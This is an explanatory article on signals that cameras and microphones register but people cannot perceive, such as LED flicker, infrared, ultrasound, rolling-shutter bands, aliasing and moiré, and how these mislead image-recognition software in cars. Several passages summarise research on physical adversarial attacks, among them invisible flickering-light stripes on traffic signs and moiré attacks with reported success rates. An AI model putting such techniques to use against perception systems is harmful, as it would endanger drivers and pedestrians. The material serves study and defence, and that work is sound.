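# Input signals that AI systems register and people cannot perceive

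## What sensors record and people cannot perceive

Cameras and microphones register signals that people do not notice, and they distort things that people perceive correctly. An AI system that takes its input from such a device works from the recording rather than the scene, so it can fail because of something its designers and testers never saw or heard. A *hidden input channel* is a physical or digital signal that affects an AI system's input but that people do not perceive when they look or listen. Much of the research concerns cars that use software to find signs, lanes and pedestrians in camera images.

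Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, lit a traffic sign with an LED lamp that flickered too fast for people to notice. The eye blends the flashes into steady light, so a driver sees an evenly lit sign and an ordinary lamp. The camera, though working normally, records coloured stripes across the sign, which can cause sign-reading software to mistake it for a different one. The stripes appear because the camera has a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another, so rows exposed during a flash look different from their neighbours.

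People cannot perceive some signals at all, such as infrared light or a tone above the range of hearing. They can see others but think nothing of them. A fine pattern of lines looks like decoration, yet on an image sensor it can produce moiré, broad false bands that interfere with the software's recognition of an object. In other cases, the person looks at an original photograph with nothing unusual in it while the model receives an altered copy. A tester would have to open that copy to find the change.

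### The limits of human sight and hearing

The flicker fusion threshold is the rate above which a flickering light looks steady to a person under given conditions. Mankowska, Grzywinska and colleagues (2022), in *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing*, put it at 50 to 90 hertz (cycles per second), the range most textbooks give. The threshold rises with the light's brightness and size. Cai, Bozorgian and colleagues (2024), in *elaTCSF*, gathered earlier measurements to model flicker, with thresholds ranging from about 8 Hz to about 94 Hz. The threshold also depends on where the light falls in the visual field, though researchers have disagreed for some 120 years about whether people detect flicker best at the centre of their gaze or a little to the side.

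Davis, Hsieh and Lee (2015), in *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz*, found that people can see flicker at much higher rates when the flickering light contains a sharp edge. Ten people in their twenties, including two of the researchers, sat in a dark room and watched a patch of light from a high-speed projector. In one condition, the whole patch alternated between bright and black. In the other, one half was bright while the other was black, and the two halves kept swapping, which created a sharp edge down the middle. At each rate, viewers adjusted the background light until they could only just see flicker. With the plain patch, flicker disappeared near 65 Hz, close to the textbook figure. With the edge, every viewer still saw artifacts above 200 Hz, the median viewer stopped seeing them only above 500 Hz, and several people reported them above 800 Hz.

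The probable reason is the saccade, a fast jump of the eyes from one point to another. During a saccade the edge sweeps across the retina, so bright and dark phases that would otherwise blend on one spot land side by side. Davis and colleagues did not track eye movements, so this remains a hypothesis. When they defocused the projector to blur the edge for two viewers, sensitivity fell, as the hypothesis predicts.

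The same eye movements past a small, bright, flickering lamp produce a row of separate dots or dashes, called the *phantom array*. In *Saccadic eye movement speed is related to variations in phantom array effect*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2023) had people in a darkroom sweep their gaze past an intense white LED 0.2 mm across. Participants saw the light twice, once at the test rate and once at a much higher rate, and had to pick the showing that produced the array, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For rightward movements, average accuracy stayed above 75% up to 6 kHz (6,000 Hz), and the third or so of participants with the fastest eye movements had a mean threshold of 10 kHz. These averages exclude six of the 27 recruits, who could not see the array even at 1 kHz, so they describe only people who can see the effect.

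Stanikunas, Bliumas and colleagues (2026), in *Perisaccadic perception of flashing stimulus*, used a red LED less than a hundredth as bright, and the effect faded at much lower frequencies. Sixteen of their 19 observers could count dashes at 1 kHz, ten at 1.6 kHz, three at 1.8 kHz, and only one at 2.4 kHz and above. The two experiments also differed in the colour and size of the light and in the task, so brightness may not fully explain the difference. Many car lights flicker at 200 Hz, which can make the phantom array annoyingly visible, according to Hibbard, Allen and colleagues (2026) in *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress*. They attribute the large differences between people to eye speed, which varies about twofold, and contrast sensitivity, which varies about fourfold.

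Whether flicker is invisible depends on the viewer, the scene and how the eyes are moving. Guo and colleagues rely on the 50 to 90 Hz range when they call their stripes invisible. That range seems a fair first estimate for a lamp that brightens and dims a whole sign at once, since the 500 Hz result came from a pattern that swapped bright and dark across an edge, which a single lamp does not do. A driver is more likely to notice the flicker through the phantom array, when glancing past the lit plate at night. That driver would briefly see a row of ghost images, not the coloured bands in the recording, and would have little reason to connect them with the car's software.

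The visible spectrum also has no precise limits. *Visible radiation* (2020), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Commission on Illumination (CIE), places the lower limit between 360 and 400 nanometres and the upper limit between 760 and 830, depending on the observer and on how much light reaches the retina. *Seeing nonspectral colors with single wavelength stimulation in two-photon vision* describes people perceiving pulsed infrared lasers at wavelengths up to 1200 nanometres. A light-sensitive molecule in the eye absorbs two photons together, and the light appears to have roughly half its real wavelength. People don't encounter such lasers in everyday life, so for most purposes near-infrared light, just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, counts as unseen.

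The usual range of human hearing is 20 Hz to 20 kHz, but few adults can hear the highest frequencies in it. *Extended high-frequency audiometry in healthy adults with different age groups* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2021) reports the share of ears that responded to pure tones in 162 healthy people.

| Age | 14 kHz | 16 kHz | 18 kHz | 20 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 100% | 100% | 78.3% | 52.2% |
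| 31–40 | 96.0% | 64.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| 41–50 | 79.5% | 38.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 51–60 | 59.0% | 30.8% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 61–70 | 45.2% | 16.1% | 0% | 0% |

Luengrungrus, Thanawirattananit and Teeramatwanich (2024), in *Normative Data of Extended High Frequency Audiometry in Normal Hearing Subjects*, found much better hearing in Thailand. At 16 kHz, every ear responded in volunteers up to the age of 60, as did about 80% of ears in people in their sixties, though the older volunteers needed very loud tones. The Thai study screened volunteers for good hearing up to 8 kHz, while Wang and colleagues screened only up to 2 kHz, which may account for much of the gap. Either way, a 25-year-old tester can clearly hear an 18 kHz sound that a 50-year-old colleague cannot hear at all. *Perception Mechanism of Bone-Conducted Ultrasound and Its Clinical Use* reports that people can hear ultrasound up to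 at least 120 kHz when it arrives through bone rather than air.

### The limits of cameras and microphones

Silicon, the material of most camera sensors, responds to near-infrared light up to about 1100 nm, as *Color Restoration of RGBN Multispectral Filter Array Sensor Images* notes. An ordinary camera stays close to human vision only because its maker has put an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor. With the filter in place, the camera covers about 380 to 780 nm, according to Park and Jeon (2020), in *An Acquisition Method for Visible and Near Infrared Images*. They removed it from a consumer camera and modelled what each pixel then records in a colour channel *F*:

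$$d_F = \int_{\text{visible}} T_F\,E\,R\,d\lambda \;+\; \int_{\text{near-infrared}} T_F\,E\,R\,d\lambda \;+\; e_F$$

Here *E* is the strength of the light source at each wavelength λ, *R* the share that the object reflects, *T* the share that the colour filter lets through, and *e* the sensor's noise. The sensor outputs only the total, so it is impossible to tell from a single reading how much of a "green" value came from green light. To separate the visible part from the near-infrared part, Park and Jeon had to combine four colour channels whose response to near-infrared they had measured beforehand.

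Microphones are often not deliberately matched to the range of human hearing. In *Near-Ultrasonic Transfer Function and SNR of Differential MEMS Microphones Suitable for Photoacoustics*, Falkhofen and Wolff (2023) tested four ordinary MEMS microphones, a cheap and very small type made on silicon, between 20 and 80 kHz and found that all four picked up ultrasound. Their sensitivity rose and fell steeply with frequency, with a first resonance (a frequency at which the microphone responds especially strongly) between 20 and 37 kHz. Manufacturers often give noise figures only up to 20 kHz, so an engineer who relies on the data sheet may not know how the microphone behaves above that. *Assembling cheap, high-performance microphones for recording terrestrial wildlife* explains that older electret microphones respond weakly to ultrasound because their diaphragms are larger and heavier. Replacing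 an electret microphone with a MEMS one could therefore make a device more sensitive to ultrasound without any change that a listener would hear.

### From the scene to the model

Light in front of a camera goes through a long chain of processing before it enters a model as numbers. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of image processing in autonomous vehicles, divides this chain into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application.

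Light first passes through one or more lenses. Some of these move to focus, and sound can disturb them enough to distort the picture. The light then passes through a mosaic of tiny colour filters, which are needed because the light-sensitive elements cannot tell colours apart. In the common Bayer pattern, each block of four pixels has two green filters, one red and one blue. Each pixel measures one colour, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so only a third of the colour values in the finished picture are measured. Some car cameras replace several of the coloured filters with clear ones, which let in more light but lose colour information that a person at the roadside can still see.

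The sensor then turns charge into numbers, usually row by row. Many sensors also correct defective pixels, crop the frame, adjust tones and remove some noise on the chip, before the rest of the system receives the image. Car cameras often use temporal HDR, which merges several exposures taken in quick succession so that bright and dark areas both show detail. A light that was on during only some of those exposures leaves a trace in the merged image that matches no single moment in the scene. Kühr and colleagues found no security research aimed at the on-chip steps.

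The raw readings then go to the image signal processor (ISP), the hardware and software that turn them into a finished image. It fills in missing colours, sets the white balance, corrects colour and tone, removes noise, sharpens edges, and usually stores each value with fewer bits than the sensor supplied. Engineers have traditionally tuned these steps to please human viewers, and *FreqAdapt* (2026) points out that errors and losses can accumulate from one step to the next. *UniISP* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a street scene in which a detection program misses a vehicle in the upper left corner, and attributes the miss to information that the ISP discarded. This is a single picture, chosen to introduce the paper's own replacement for the ISP, so it does not establish how often such misses happen. But it illustrates the problem for an inspector, who may see nothing wrong with the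 processed image.

The software that receives a camera's images often also adjusts the sensor's exposure and gain in response to them, so a bright light in one frame can change how the camera records the next.

Last, software may crop, shrink or compress the image to suit the model. Anthropic describes this step for its Claude models in *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, part of the Claude Platform Docs. On the standard tier, a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels shrinks to 1456 by 819, which leaves about 58% of the pixels. Software then pads the right and bottom edges with blank pixels and divides the image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels. A scanned page of 1075 by 1520 pixels also shrinks, even though both sides are within the maximum length, because the number of patches is limited too. By default, the software shrinks oversized images without an error message, but developers can choose to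 get an error instead. According to the Claude Platform Docs, the model receives only the first frame of an animated file, even though a user can watch the whole animation.

People see few of these intermediate versions. In a car, the view on the dashboard screen and the input to the driving software can come from different branches of the same chain. Researchers have paid little attention to the middle of this chain. Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues classified, five concern the data preparation layer, compared with 14 for the physical world and 15 for the sensor.

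### What the model does with the image

A *classifier* takes an image and assigns it a label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A *detector* also locates objects, marking each with a box, a label and a score called the *detector confidence*. The system ignores any object whose score falls below a set threshold. Car software for reading signs commonly uses both. The detector finds the sign, and the classifier receives only the cropped piece of the image that contains it. In the experiment with the flickering lamp, the stripes had almost no effect on the detector, so the software still found a sign, but the classifier gave it the wrong label.

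An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong result. The alteration may be digital, such as a change to the numbers in a file, or physical, such as light from a lamp. Some adversarial examples use hidden input channels, but others are visible to people, as a sticker on a stop sign can be. Hidden channels can also carry signals that no adversary put there, such as the bands an ordinary street lamp can leave across a camera image.

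## How sampling turns one signal into another

*Sampling* means measuring a continuous signal at separate moments or places. A video camera samples light in time, once per frame or once per row of the sensor, and in space, once per pixel. Software that receives the video has only the measured values. These values describe the light well if it varies slowly compared with the sampling, but if it varies too fast, they can match a slower signal that was never in the scene. Engineers call this effect *aliasing*.

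### The sampling theorem

The sampling theorem gives the rate at which samples capture a signal completely. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, proved it for signals that are *band-limited*, meaning that they contain no frequencies above some limit of *W* hertz. The values of such a signal at moments 1/(2*W*) seconds apart determine it everywhere, including between the samples. Modern versions require a sampling rate *f*<sub>s</sub> slightly above that:

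$$f_s > 2W$$

The intuition is that a signal with no frequencies above *W* cannot change much in less than half a cycle of its fastest component, so nothing important can happen between two samples. The proof shows that this holds exactly. Shannon wrote the signal in terms of its spectrum, the amount of each frequency it contains, and showed that the samples are the coefficients of a Fourier series for that spectrum. The samples therefore fix the spectrum, and the spectrum fixes the signal. To rebuild the signal *x*(*t*) from its samples *x*<sub>n</sub>, one places a pulse at each sample and adds up the pulses:

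$$x(t)=\sum_{n} x_n\,\frac{\sin \pi(2Wt-n)}{\pi(2Wt-n)}$$

Each pulse reaches its full height at its own sample and is zero at all the others, so it does not change their values.

The sampling rate must be more than twice the signal's highest frequency, because taking exactly two samples per cycle can miss a signal entirely. At that rate, a cosine sampled at its peaks and troughs gives +1, −1, +1, −1, but a sine of the same frequency sampled at the same moments gives zero every time.

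Shannon called the theorem "common knowledge in the communication art" and cited the mathematician J. M. Whittaker and the engineers Harry Nyquist, W. R. Bennett and Dennis Gabor. Kinnosuke Ogura had proved a version in 1920, and Vladimir Kotelnikov found it independently in 1933. The usual name, the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, honours Nyquist's work on telegraphy in the 1920s, although his papers do not state the theorem.

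Real light is only roughly band-limited because, as Shannon noted, no signal can be strictly limited in both frequency and duration. Pulse-width modulation (PWM) dims a lamp by switching it on and off quickly and varying the share of time it is on. The resulting light is far from band-limited, since the abrupt switching produces the basic flicker frequency and a long series of its multiples. The sharp edge of a painted letter is also far from band-limited in spatial frequency.

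### The apparent frequency

Suppose a camera samples a light that varies as a cosine of frequency *f*. Sample number *n* falls at time *n*/*f*<sub>s</sub>. Adding or removing whole turns does not change a cosine, so for any whole number *k*:

$$\cos\left(2\pi f\,\frac{n}{f_s}\right)=\cos\left(2\pi f\,\frac{n}{f_s}-2\pi kn\right)=\cos\left(2\pi (f-kf_s)\,\frac{n}{f_s}\right)$$

The left side is the original light. The right side is a light of frequency *f* − *kf*<sub>s</sub>, and every one of its samples is the same. A cosine also has the same value for a positive and a negative angle, so the sign of the frequency drops out. The apparent frequency is

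$$f_a=|f-kf_s|$$

where *k* is the whole number nearest to *f*/*f*<sub>s</sub>. The result is never more than half the sampling rate, a limit called the *Nyquist frequency*.

In InformIT's *Understanding Digital Signal Processing*, a 7 kHz tone sampled 6,000 times a second produces exactly the same samples as a 1 kHz tone. A program that measures energy at 1 kHz will therefore find some, although the input contains none. Hasegawa-Johnson's *Lecture 6* (2023) shows a 10 kHz tone turning into a 6 kHz tone at 16,000 samples a second. It also shows that the same thing happens when software discards samples from a correctly sampled recording, as it may when shrinking an image or converting audio.

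Sampling can turn a tiny difference between two lamps into a large difference on video. Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues (2021), in *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics*, considered a camera that takes 30 frames per second. An LED that flickers at 180 Hz completes exactly six cycles between frames, so each frame records it at the same point in its cycle. The formula gives an apparent frequency of |180 − 6 × 30| = 0 Hz, and the lamp looks steady. At 180.5 Hz, the lamp completes six cycles and one sixtieth of another between frames. The extra sixtieths add up to a full cycle after 60 frames, or two seconds, so the recorded lamp pulses at 0.5 Hz, which Wittpahl and colleagues compare to a car's turn signal. To a person, both lamps look constantly lit.

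A steady recording can still be wrong. If every frame is exposed during the off part of the 180 Hz lamp's cycle, the lamp appears to be off the whole time.

The same coincidence can mislead a tester. In *Describing and Sampling the LED Flicker Signal*, Sumner (2020) simulated a 30-frame-per-second camera filming a flickering test chart and took measurements from a strip 20 rows high. At 150 Hz, a multiple of the frame rate, every frame measured the same small part of the lamp's cycle, so a gap of 318 degrees out of 360 remained however long the video ran. Changing the lamp to 151 Hz reduced the largest gap to 2.2 degrees.

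No calculation on a camera's samples can show which of the matching signals was really there, so choosing between them takes outside knowledge. Lamps on mains electricity brighten in both halves of each alternating cycle, so they flicker at twice the mains frequency, which is 100 Hz on a 50 Hz supply and 120 Hz on a 60 Hz supply. Vatansever, Dirik and Memon (2019), in *Detecting the Presence of ENF Signal in Digital Videos*, used this to check whether videos contained a trace of the local grid. Because they knew in advance that the lamps would flicker at 100 Hz, they could look for the alias at |100 − 3 × 29.97| = 10.09 Hz in video shot at 29.97 frames per second. They filmed 160 videos in Turkey, half of them under mains-powered lamps. Their best measure separated the two halves with a score of 0.973, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

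An analyst can confidently mistake an effect of a video's frame rate for flicker from electric lighting. In *Frame Rate, Not the Grid*, Wyton and Rehman (2026) examined tools that look for flicker at 100 Hz (from a 50 Hz grid) or 120 Hz (from a 60 Hz grid) to decide which kind of grid lit a video and whether the video is genuine. Automatic exposure and video compression cause small changes in brightness from one frame to the next. These changes repeat at the frame rate and produce energy at its multiples, which include 100 Hz for video at 25 frames per second and 120 Hz for video at 30. The tools therefore classified all 100 clips from StepVideo, a 25-frame-per-second video generator, as filmed on a 50 Hz grid, and 99% of those from Sora, which runs at 30, as filmed on a 60 Hz grid, although no lamp had lit any of them. Across 804 genuine and generated clips, the strength of the supposed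 flicker separated the two kinds no better than chance.

### Exposure time as an average

The formulas so far treat each sample as an instant. A real sensor collects light for a period, the *exposure time T*, and records the total. Dividing by *T* gives the average brightness over the window:

$$y(t)=\frac{1}{T}\int_{t}^{t+T}L(\tau)\,d\tau$$

If the brightness *L* is a constant level plus a cosine ripple of frequency *f*, the average keeps the constant level and multiplies the ripple by

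$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi fT)}{\pi fT}\right|$$

For a lamp with a 100 Hz ripple, this gives:

| Exposure time | Share of the ripple that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | 98% |
| 5 ms | 64% |
| 10 ms | 0% |
| 15 ms | 21% |
| 16.7 ms (1/60 s) | 17% |
| 20 ms | 0% |

One cycle of a 100 Hz lamp lasts 10 ms. A 10 ms window contains every part of the cycle exactly once, so it collects the same total light wherever in the cycle it begins. This is true of any repeating waveform, including the hard on-off switching of PWM. A 1 ms window covers only a tenth of the cycle, so its total depends on how bright the lamp is during that tenth. A 15 ms window is longer than the cycle, but its total still varies because it contains one full cycle and half of another, which may be the bright half or the dark half.

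Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BurstDeflicker*, used both effects to build a collection of paired photographs for training flicker-removal software. They put cameras on tripods in 369 places, including offices, supermarkets and subway stations, and took bursts at exposures of 1/1000 to 1/2000 of a second to capture the flicker. For a clean version of each scene, they used 1/50 or 1/60 of a second, depending on the local mains frequency. Each of these longer exposures spans two whole flicker cycles on the matching grid, but 1/60 of a second on a 50 Hz grid would leave some flicker, as the table shows.

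Cameras often can't use such a long exposure because moving objects would blur. An object passing at 30 metres per second travels 3 cm in 1 ms but 30 cm in 10 ms. In bright daylight, a long exposure can also saturate the sensor. The method also needs a known flicker frequency. Mains lamps have one, but as Wittpahl and colleagues point out, LED designers can choose almost any frequency above about 90 Hz, so no single exposure time suits every lamp.

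Car cameras with "LED flicker mitigation" mostly only keep the exposure long enough to catch at least one flash. For lamps at 90 Hz or more, that takes about 11 ms. Wittpahl and colleagues simulated 5 ms and 11 ms exposures. With a lamp at 70 Hz that was on for 10% of each cycle, many of the 5 ms exposures missed the flash. By calculation, a 5 ms exposure that starts at a random moment misses it more than half the time. An 11 ms exposure always catches at least one flash of a 130 Hz lamp, but it catches one in some frames and two in others, so the recorded brightness can still double from one frame to the next.

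The averaging formula also assumes a single, continuous exposure. Sumner points out that it fails for cameras that merge several exposures or process brightness non-linearly. Their response to a lamp that flickers regularly still repeats with the lamp's cycle, but a total exposure of one whole cycle no longer guarantees a steady result.

### Bands from a rolling shutter

Because a rolling shutter exposes its rows one after another, the camera samples time twice over, slowly from frame to frame and much faster from row to row. Wyton and Rehman give the moment at which row *r* of frame number *m* is exposed, which can be written as

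$$t=\frac{m}{\text{frame rate}}+r\,t_{\text{row}}$$

where *t*<sub>row</sub> is the delay between neighbouring rows. *Video from Stills* (2019) puts this delay at typically tens of microseconds. The paper describes a camera without a lens, in which light from each point of the scene spreads over many rows. Since every group of rows then holds information about the whole scene at its own moment, software can reconstruct a short video from one still image.

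An ordinary camera with a lens points each row at a different part of the scene, so a change over time turns into a pattern down the picture. Take a 100 Hz mains lamp and a delay of 20 microseconds. The lamp's cycle lasts 10 ms, and in that time the camera starts 10 ms ÷ 20 µs = 500 rows. The light and dark bands therefore repeat every 500 rows. In general,

$$\text{rows per band cycle}=\frac{1}{f\,t_{\text{row}}}$$

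An image 1,080 rows high would show just over two cycles of bands. On a 60 Hz grid, where lamps flicker at 120 Hz, the bands would repeat about every 417 rows. The bands run parallel to the sensor's rows, so they are horizontal in a picture taken with the camera upright and vertical in one taken with the camera on its side.

The frame rate determines whether the bands move. At 25 frames per second, the 100 Hz lamp completes exactly four cycles per frame, so the bands stay in place. At 30 frames per second, it completes three and a third, so the bands shift by a third of their spacing each frame. Stationary bands may be harder for software to recognise as flicker because they behave like a shadow or a mark on the object, at least while the camera and object are still.

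The exposure time sets how strong the bands are. A 10 ms exposure averages each row over a whole cycle, so the bands vanish, while a 1 ms exposure keeps almost the full ripple. *VDFP* (2026), a paper about removing bands from video of phone and computer screens, reports that shorter exposures usually make the bands worse. The exposure also blurs the bands' edges. If a lamp switches off abruptly, a 1 ms exposure at 20 microseconds per row spreads the change over 50 rows, since each of those rows was exposed partly before and partly after the switch.

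Engineers also use these bands to send data from a lamp to a camera. *Symbol Rate Maximization in Rolling-Shutter OCC* (2026) analyses how fast such a link can run. When a row's exposure overlaps two symbols in the lamp's message, the row records a mixture of both, so the receiver has to rely on the rows in between, which record only one symbol.

Steady light from other sources weakens the bands. In the model that Qu and colleagues (2025) used to make artificial flicker, the contrast of the bands is divided by *a* + 1, where *a* is the ratio of steady light to flickering light. Equal amounts of the two halve the contrast, and nine times as much steady light cuts it to a tenth. A street lamp that leaves clear bands on a wall at night can therefore leave almost none by day.

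Researchers disagree about whether to call the bands aliasing. *VDFP* and *RIFLE* (2025), both papers on photographs of screens, do. *Analysis of Rolling Shutter Effect on ENF based Video Forensics* (2019) notes that a camera can take as many samples per second as its number of rows multiplied by its frame rate, far more than twice the frequency of mains flicker, so aliasing does not arise. This view seems right for a mains lamp. At 20 microseconds per row, the sensor samples at 50,000 Hz while it reads a frame, so it records a 100 Hz ripple accurately. The error arises later, when software processes the rows only as positions, so that a change in the light appears as a mark on the object. Aliasing in the strict sense occurs when software reduces each frame to one value or tracks the same spot from frame to frame.

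Flicker-removal software compensates for the missing information by making assumptions. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two*, built a neural network that compares three photographs from a burst and looks for brightness changes that repeat regularly and line up with the sensor's rows. Several frames help because a flicker band is hard for software to distinguish from a shadow in a single image, as the 2025 paper explains.

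### Fine patterns and moiré

The same mathematics applies to space, with distance in place of time. A sensor takes one sample per pixel, so its Nyquist frequency is half a cycle per pixel, or one light and one dark stripe for every two pixels. If the lens projects a striped shirt or a distant fence onto the sensor at 0.9 cycles per pixel, the sensor records a pattern of |0.9 − 1| = 0.1 cycles per pixel. Stripes finer than a pixel then appear as false bands that repeat every ten pixels, an effect called moiré. If the subject moves slightly farther from the camera, so that the stripes reach 0.95 cycles per pixel, the bands become twice as wide.

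Colour sensors are more vulnerable because they take fewer samples of each colour. In the Bayer pattern, at most every second pixel in a row has a red filter, so the limit for red is a quarter of a cycle per pixel. Stripes at 0.45 cycles per pixel are within the limit for the green samples but exceed the limit for the red ones, where they appear as |0.45 − 0.5| = 0.05 cycles per pixel. A black-and-white pattern can then show coloured bands 20 pixels apart.

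Screens cause moiré especially often because their pixels form a regular grid, as the sensor's do. The eye blends the small red, green and blue parts of each screen pixel into one colour, but a camera may partly resolve them. Many screens also flicker, so a photograph of one can contain both moiré and rolling-shutter bands. *RIFLE* attributes moiré to spatial interference between the two grids, and flicker bands to the timing of the shutter and the screen. A tester can often tell them apart by changing the exposure time, which alters the flicker bands but leaves the moiré in place, or by moving the camera slightly, which alters the moiré.

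Niu, Guo and Wang (2021), in *Moiré Attack (MA)*, asked whether moiré can make image classifiers fail. They first photographed images on four kinds of display, using three cameras and several angles. They then gave a classifier both the photographs and the original image files, and it mislabelled some of the photographs. They give examples but no error rate, so the test shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

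The main experiment took place entirely in software. It simulated photographing a screen and added sensor noise calculated to mislead a classifier called Inception-V3. The test used 5,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The *attack success rate*, the share of images in which an attack produces the intended error, was 100% when any wrong label counted and 97% when the label had to be "hen". Rotating and dimming the images without moiré caused errors in only 16% of images.

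The experiment did not test moiré with ordinary, random noise, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the moiré did. One result suggests that it did a good deal. The altered images also fooled five other classifiers 93% to 98% of the time, although Niu and colleagues had not calculated the noise for those classifiers. Older attacks that used calculated noise alone fooled them at most 31% of the time. But steering the answer to "hen" must have depended on the noise, and an attacker cannot normally control the noise inside someone else's camera. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that a targeted attack may be difficult in practice. The risk that applies most directly to real cameras is therefore an occasional wrong label, with or without an attacker.

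### Anti-aliasing filters

An anti-aliasing filter removes frequencies above half the sampling rate before the sensor takes its samples. In a camera it is usually a thin optical layer in front of the sensor that splits each point of light into slightly separated copies. This blurs the finest patterns, which would otherwise turn into moiré, and leaves broader ones nearly unchanged. Audio equipment uses an electrical filter for the same purpose.

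Each pixel already removes some fine detail by averaging light over its whole width. An exposure averages light over time in the same way, and the same formula applies. If the light-sensitive area fills the pixel, stripes at exactly one cycle per pixel average out completely, but stripes at 0.6 cycles per pixel keep about half their contrast and reappear as a false pattern at 0.4 cycles per pixel.

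Suppose a filter splits the light into two equal copies one pixel apart. At a frequency of *f* cycles per pixel, it multiplies the contrast by |cos(π*f*)|. For the stripes at 0.6 cycles per pixel, that factor is 0.31, so the false pattern loses about two thirds of its strength. The factor is also 0.31 for real detail at 0.4 cycles per pixel, which the sensor could have recorded correctly. No practical filter passes everything below the limit and blocks everything above it, so reducing moiré also reduces sharpness. In a car camera, the filter mainly weakens the smallest details, such as the lettering on a distant sign. A designer can reduce this loss by using more and smaller pixels, which raises the limit, or accept some moiré in exchange for a sharper image.

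The filter has to come before the sensor because software cannot separate a false pattern from a real one at the same frequency. Once stripes at 0.6 cycles per pixel have become stripes at 0.4, a digital filter that removes them also removes any real stripes at 0.4. The same limit applies to sampling over time. Averaging a hundred frames of the 180 Hz lamp does not help if each frame captured it while it was off. Software that smoothed out the false 0.5 Hz pulse of the other lamp would also smooth out the flashes of a real warning light that came once every two seconds.

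## Lamp flicker that misleads cameras without an attacker

LEDs are now common in headlamps, turn signals, traffic lights and electronic road signs. Designers usually set their brightness by PWM, adjusting the *duty cycle*, the share of each on-off cycle for which the lamp is on. Wittpahl and colleagues point out that PWM gives a wider range of brightness than lowering the current, and avoids the colour shifts that LEDs show at low current. A traffic light can therefore dim at night without its red changing shade.

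The 90 Hz minimum mentioned earlier is meant for human eyes. Wittpahl and colleagues attribute it to EN 12966, a European standard for electronic road signs. Engineers who choose a duty cycle and a flicker rate above that minimum typically don't consider cameras.

### How often a camera misses the flash

In bright daylight, a camera may collect light for only a millisecond per frame. A lamp that flickers at 90 Hz with a 10% duty cycle is on for 1.11 ms of each 11.1 ms cycle. A 1 ms exposure captures some of that light if it begins between 1 ms before the flash and the end of the flash, a window of 2.11 ms. Exposures that begin at random moments therefore capture some light 2.11 ÷ 11.1 = 19% of the time, and the lamp looks switched off in the other 81% of frames. Only about 1% of exposures fall entirely within the flash and record the lamp at full brightness.

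For a lamp with frequency *f* and duty cycle *D*, the share of exposures of length *T* that catch any light is

$$P = D + fT$$

up to a maximum of 1. With a 1 ms exposure, this gives:

| Lamp frequency | On 10% of the time | On 50% of the time | On 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 Hz | 19% | 59% | 99% |
| 200 Hz | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| 500 Hz | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 Hz | 100% | 100% | 100% |

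The worst combination is a slow lamp with a low duty cycle in bright surroundings, where the camera keeps its exposures short.

The 19% is an average over random timings. A real camera takes frames at regular intervals, so the dark frames can come in long runs. At 30 frames per second, a 90.1 Hz lamp has an alias at 0.1 Hz, so the lamp appears dark in the recording for about eight seconds and then lit for about two. Software would gain nothing by waiting a few frames for the light to reappear, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 100 metres in those eight seconds.

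### Signs that vanish and lamps that seem to blink

According to Wittpahl and colleagues, flicker can make traffic lights, speed signs and safety messages harder for driver-assistance systems to detect, and software may mistake a flickering headlamp for a turn signal. *LED Applications on Traffic Control Devices*, a research proposal from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), reports that detection systems in automated vehicles receive blank images from LEDs that look steady to people. It extends the concern to traffic signals, beacons, street lamps and vehicle lights. Neither document includes figures on how often such failures happen, and AASHTO wrote its proposal to argue for a $500,000 study.

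A steady signal can also appear to flash. According to AASHTO, the recommended US range for flashing traffic devices is 50 to 120 flashes per minute, or about 0.8 to 2 Hz. An LED signal would appear to pulse within that range on video if its frequency were one or two hertz away from a multiple of the camera's frame rate. The difference matters because in the United States a flashing red light means the same as a stop sign, while a steady one means that drivers must wait.

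A flickering lamp can cause trouble even when it is outside the camera's view. *Flicker Detection*, a guide from the camera test equipment maker Image Engineering, distinguishes *illuminant flicker*, where the lamp is in view, from *reflectance flicker*, where a lamp outside the view lights the scene. The headlights of an approaching car cause illuminant flicker. The lighting in a parking garage can cause reflectance flicker, which changes the recorded brightness of everything the lamp lights, including people and objects without lights of their own.

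Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, pointed a network camera at a motionless scene of model cars and people under a fluorescent lamp flickering at 120 Hz. They counted the objects that the popular detector YOLOv5 found in each frame. The count should have stayed the same, but it changed by up to 13.0% of the true number of objects from one frame to the next. Under a flicker-free light, the largest change between consecutive frames fell to 8.7%, and the largest variation within any ten consecutive frames fell from 17.4% to 13.0%. The new light may also have altered the scene's brightness or colour, so flicker may not explain the whole improvement.

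Other influences were about as strong. Switching off video compression had earlier cut the largest frame-to-frame change from 17.4% to 13.0%. Paul and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to the camera's automatic exposure and gain adjustments, which keep the video pleasant to watch. When they retrained YOLOv5 to cope with such small changes, object-tracking software made about 40% fewer mistakes. The experiment used a small indoor scene and a fluorescent lamp, so the percentages are weak evidence about roads. PWM lamps, which switch off completely in each cycle, might disturb a detector more.

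### Three measures of flicker

To compare cameras, carmakers need a number for how badly each one handles flicker. The P2020 working group at the engineering association IEEE proposed three such measures. Wittpahl and colleagues tested them in a simulation because there were too many combinations of lamps and camera settings to try with real equipment.

The *flicker modulation index* (FMI) compares the highest and lowest brightness that a camera records for a lamp over a whole video:

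$$\text{FMI} = 100 \times \frac{X_{\max}-X_{\min}}{X_{\max}+X_{\min}}$$

A lower score means less flicker. But a lamp that looks dark in every frame can score 0, the best possible result, because its recorded brightness never changes.

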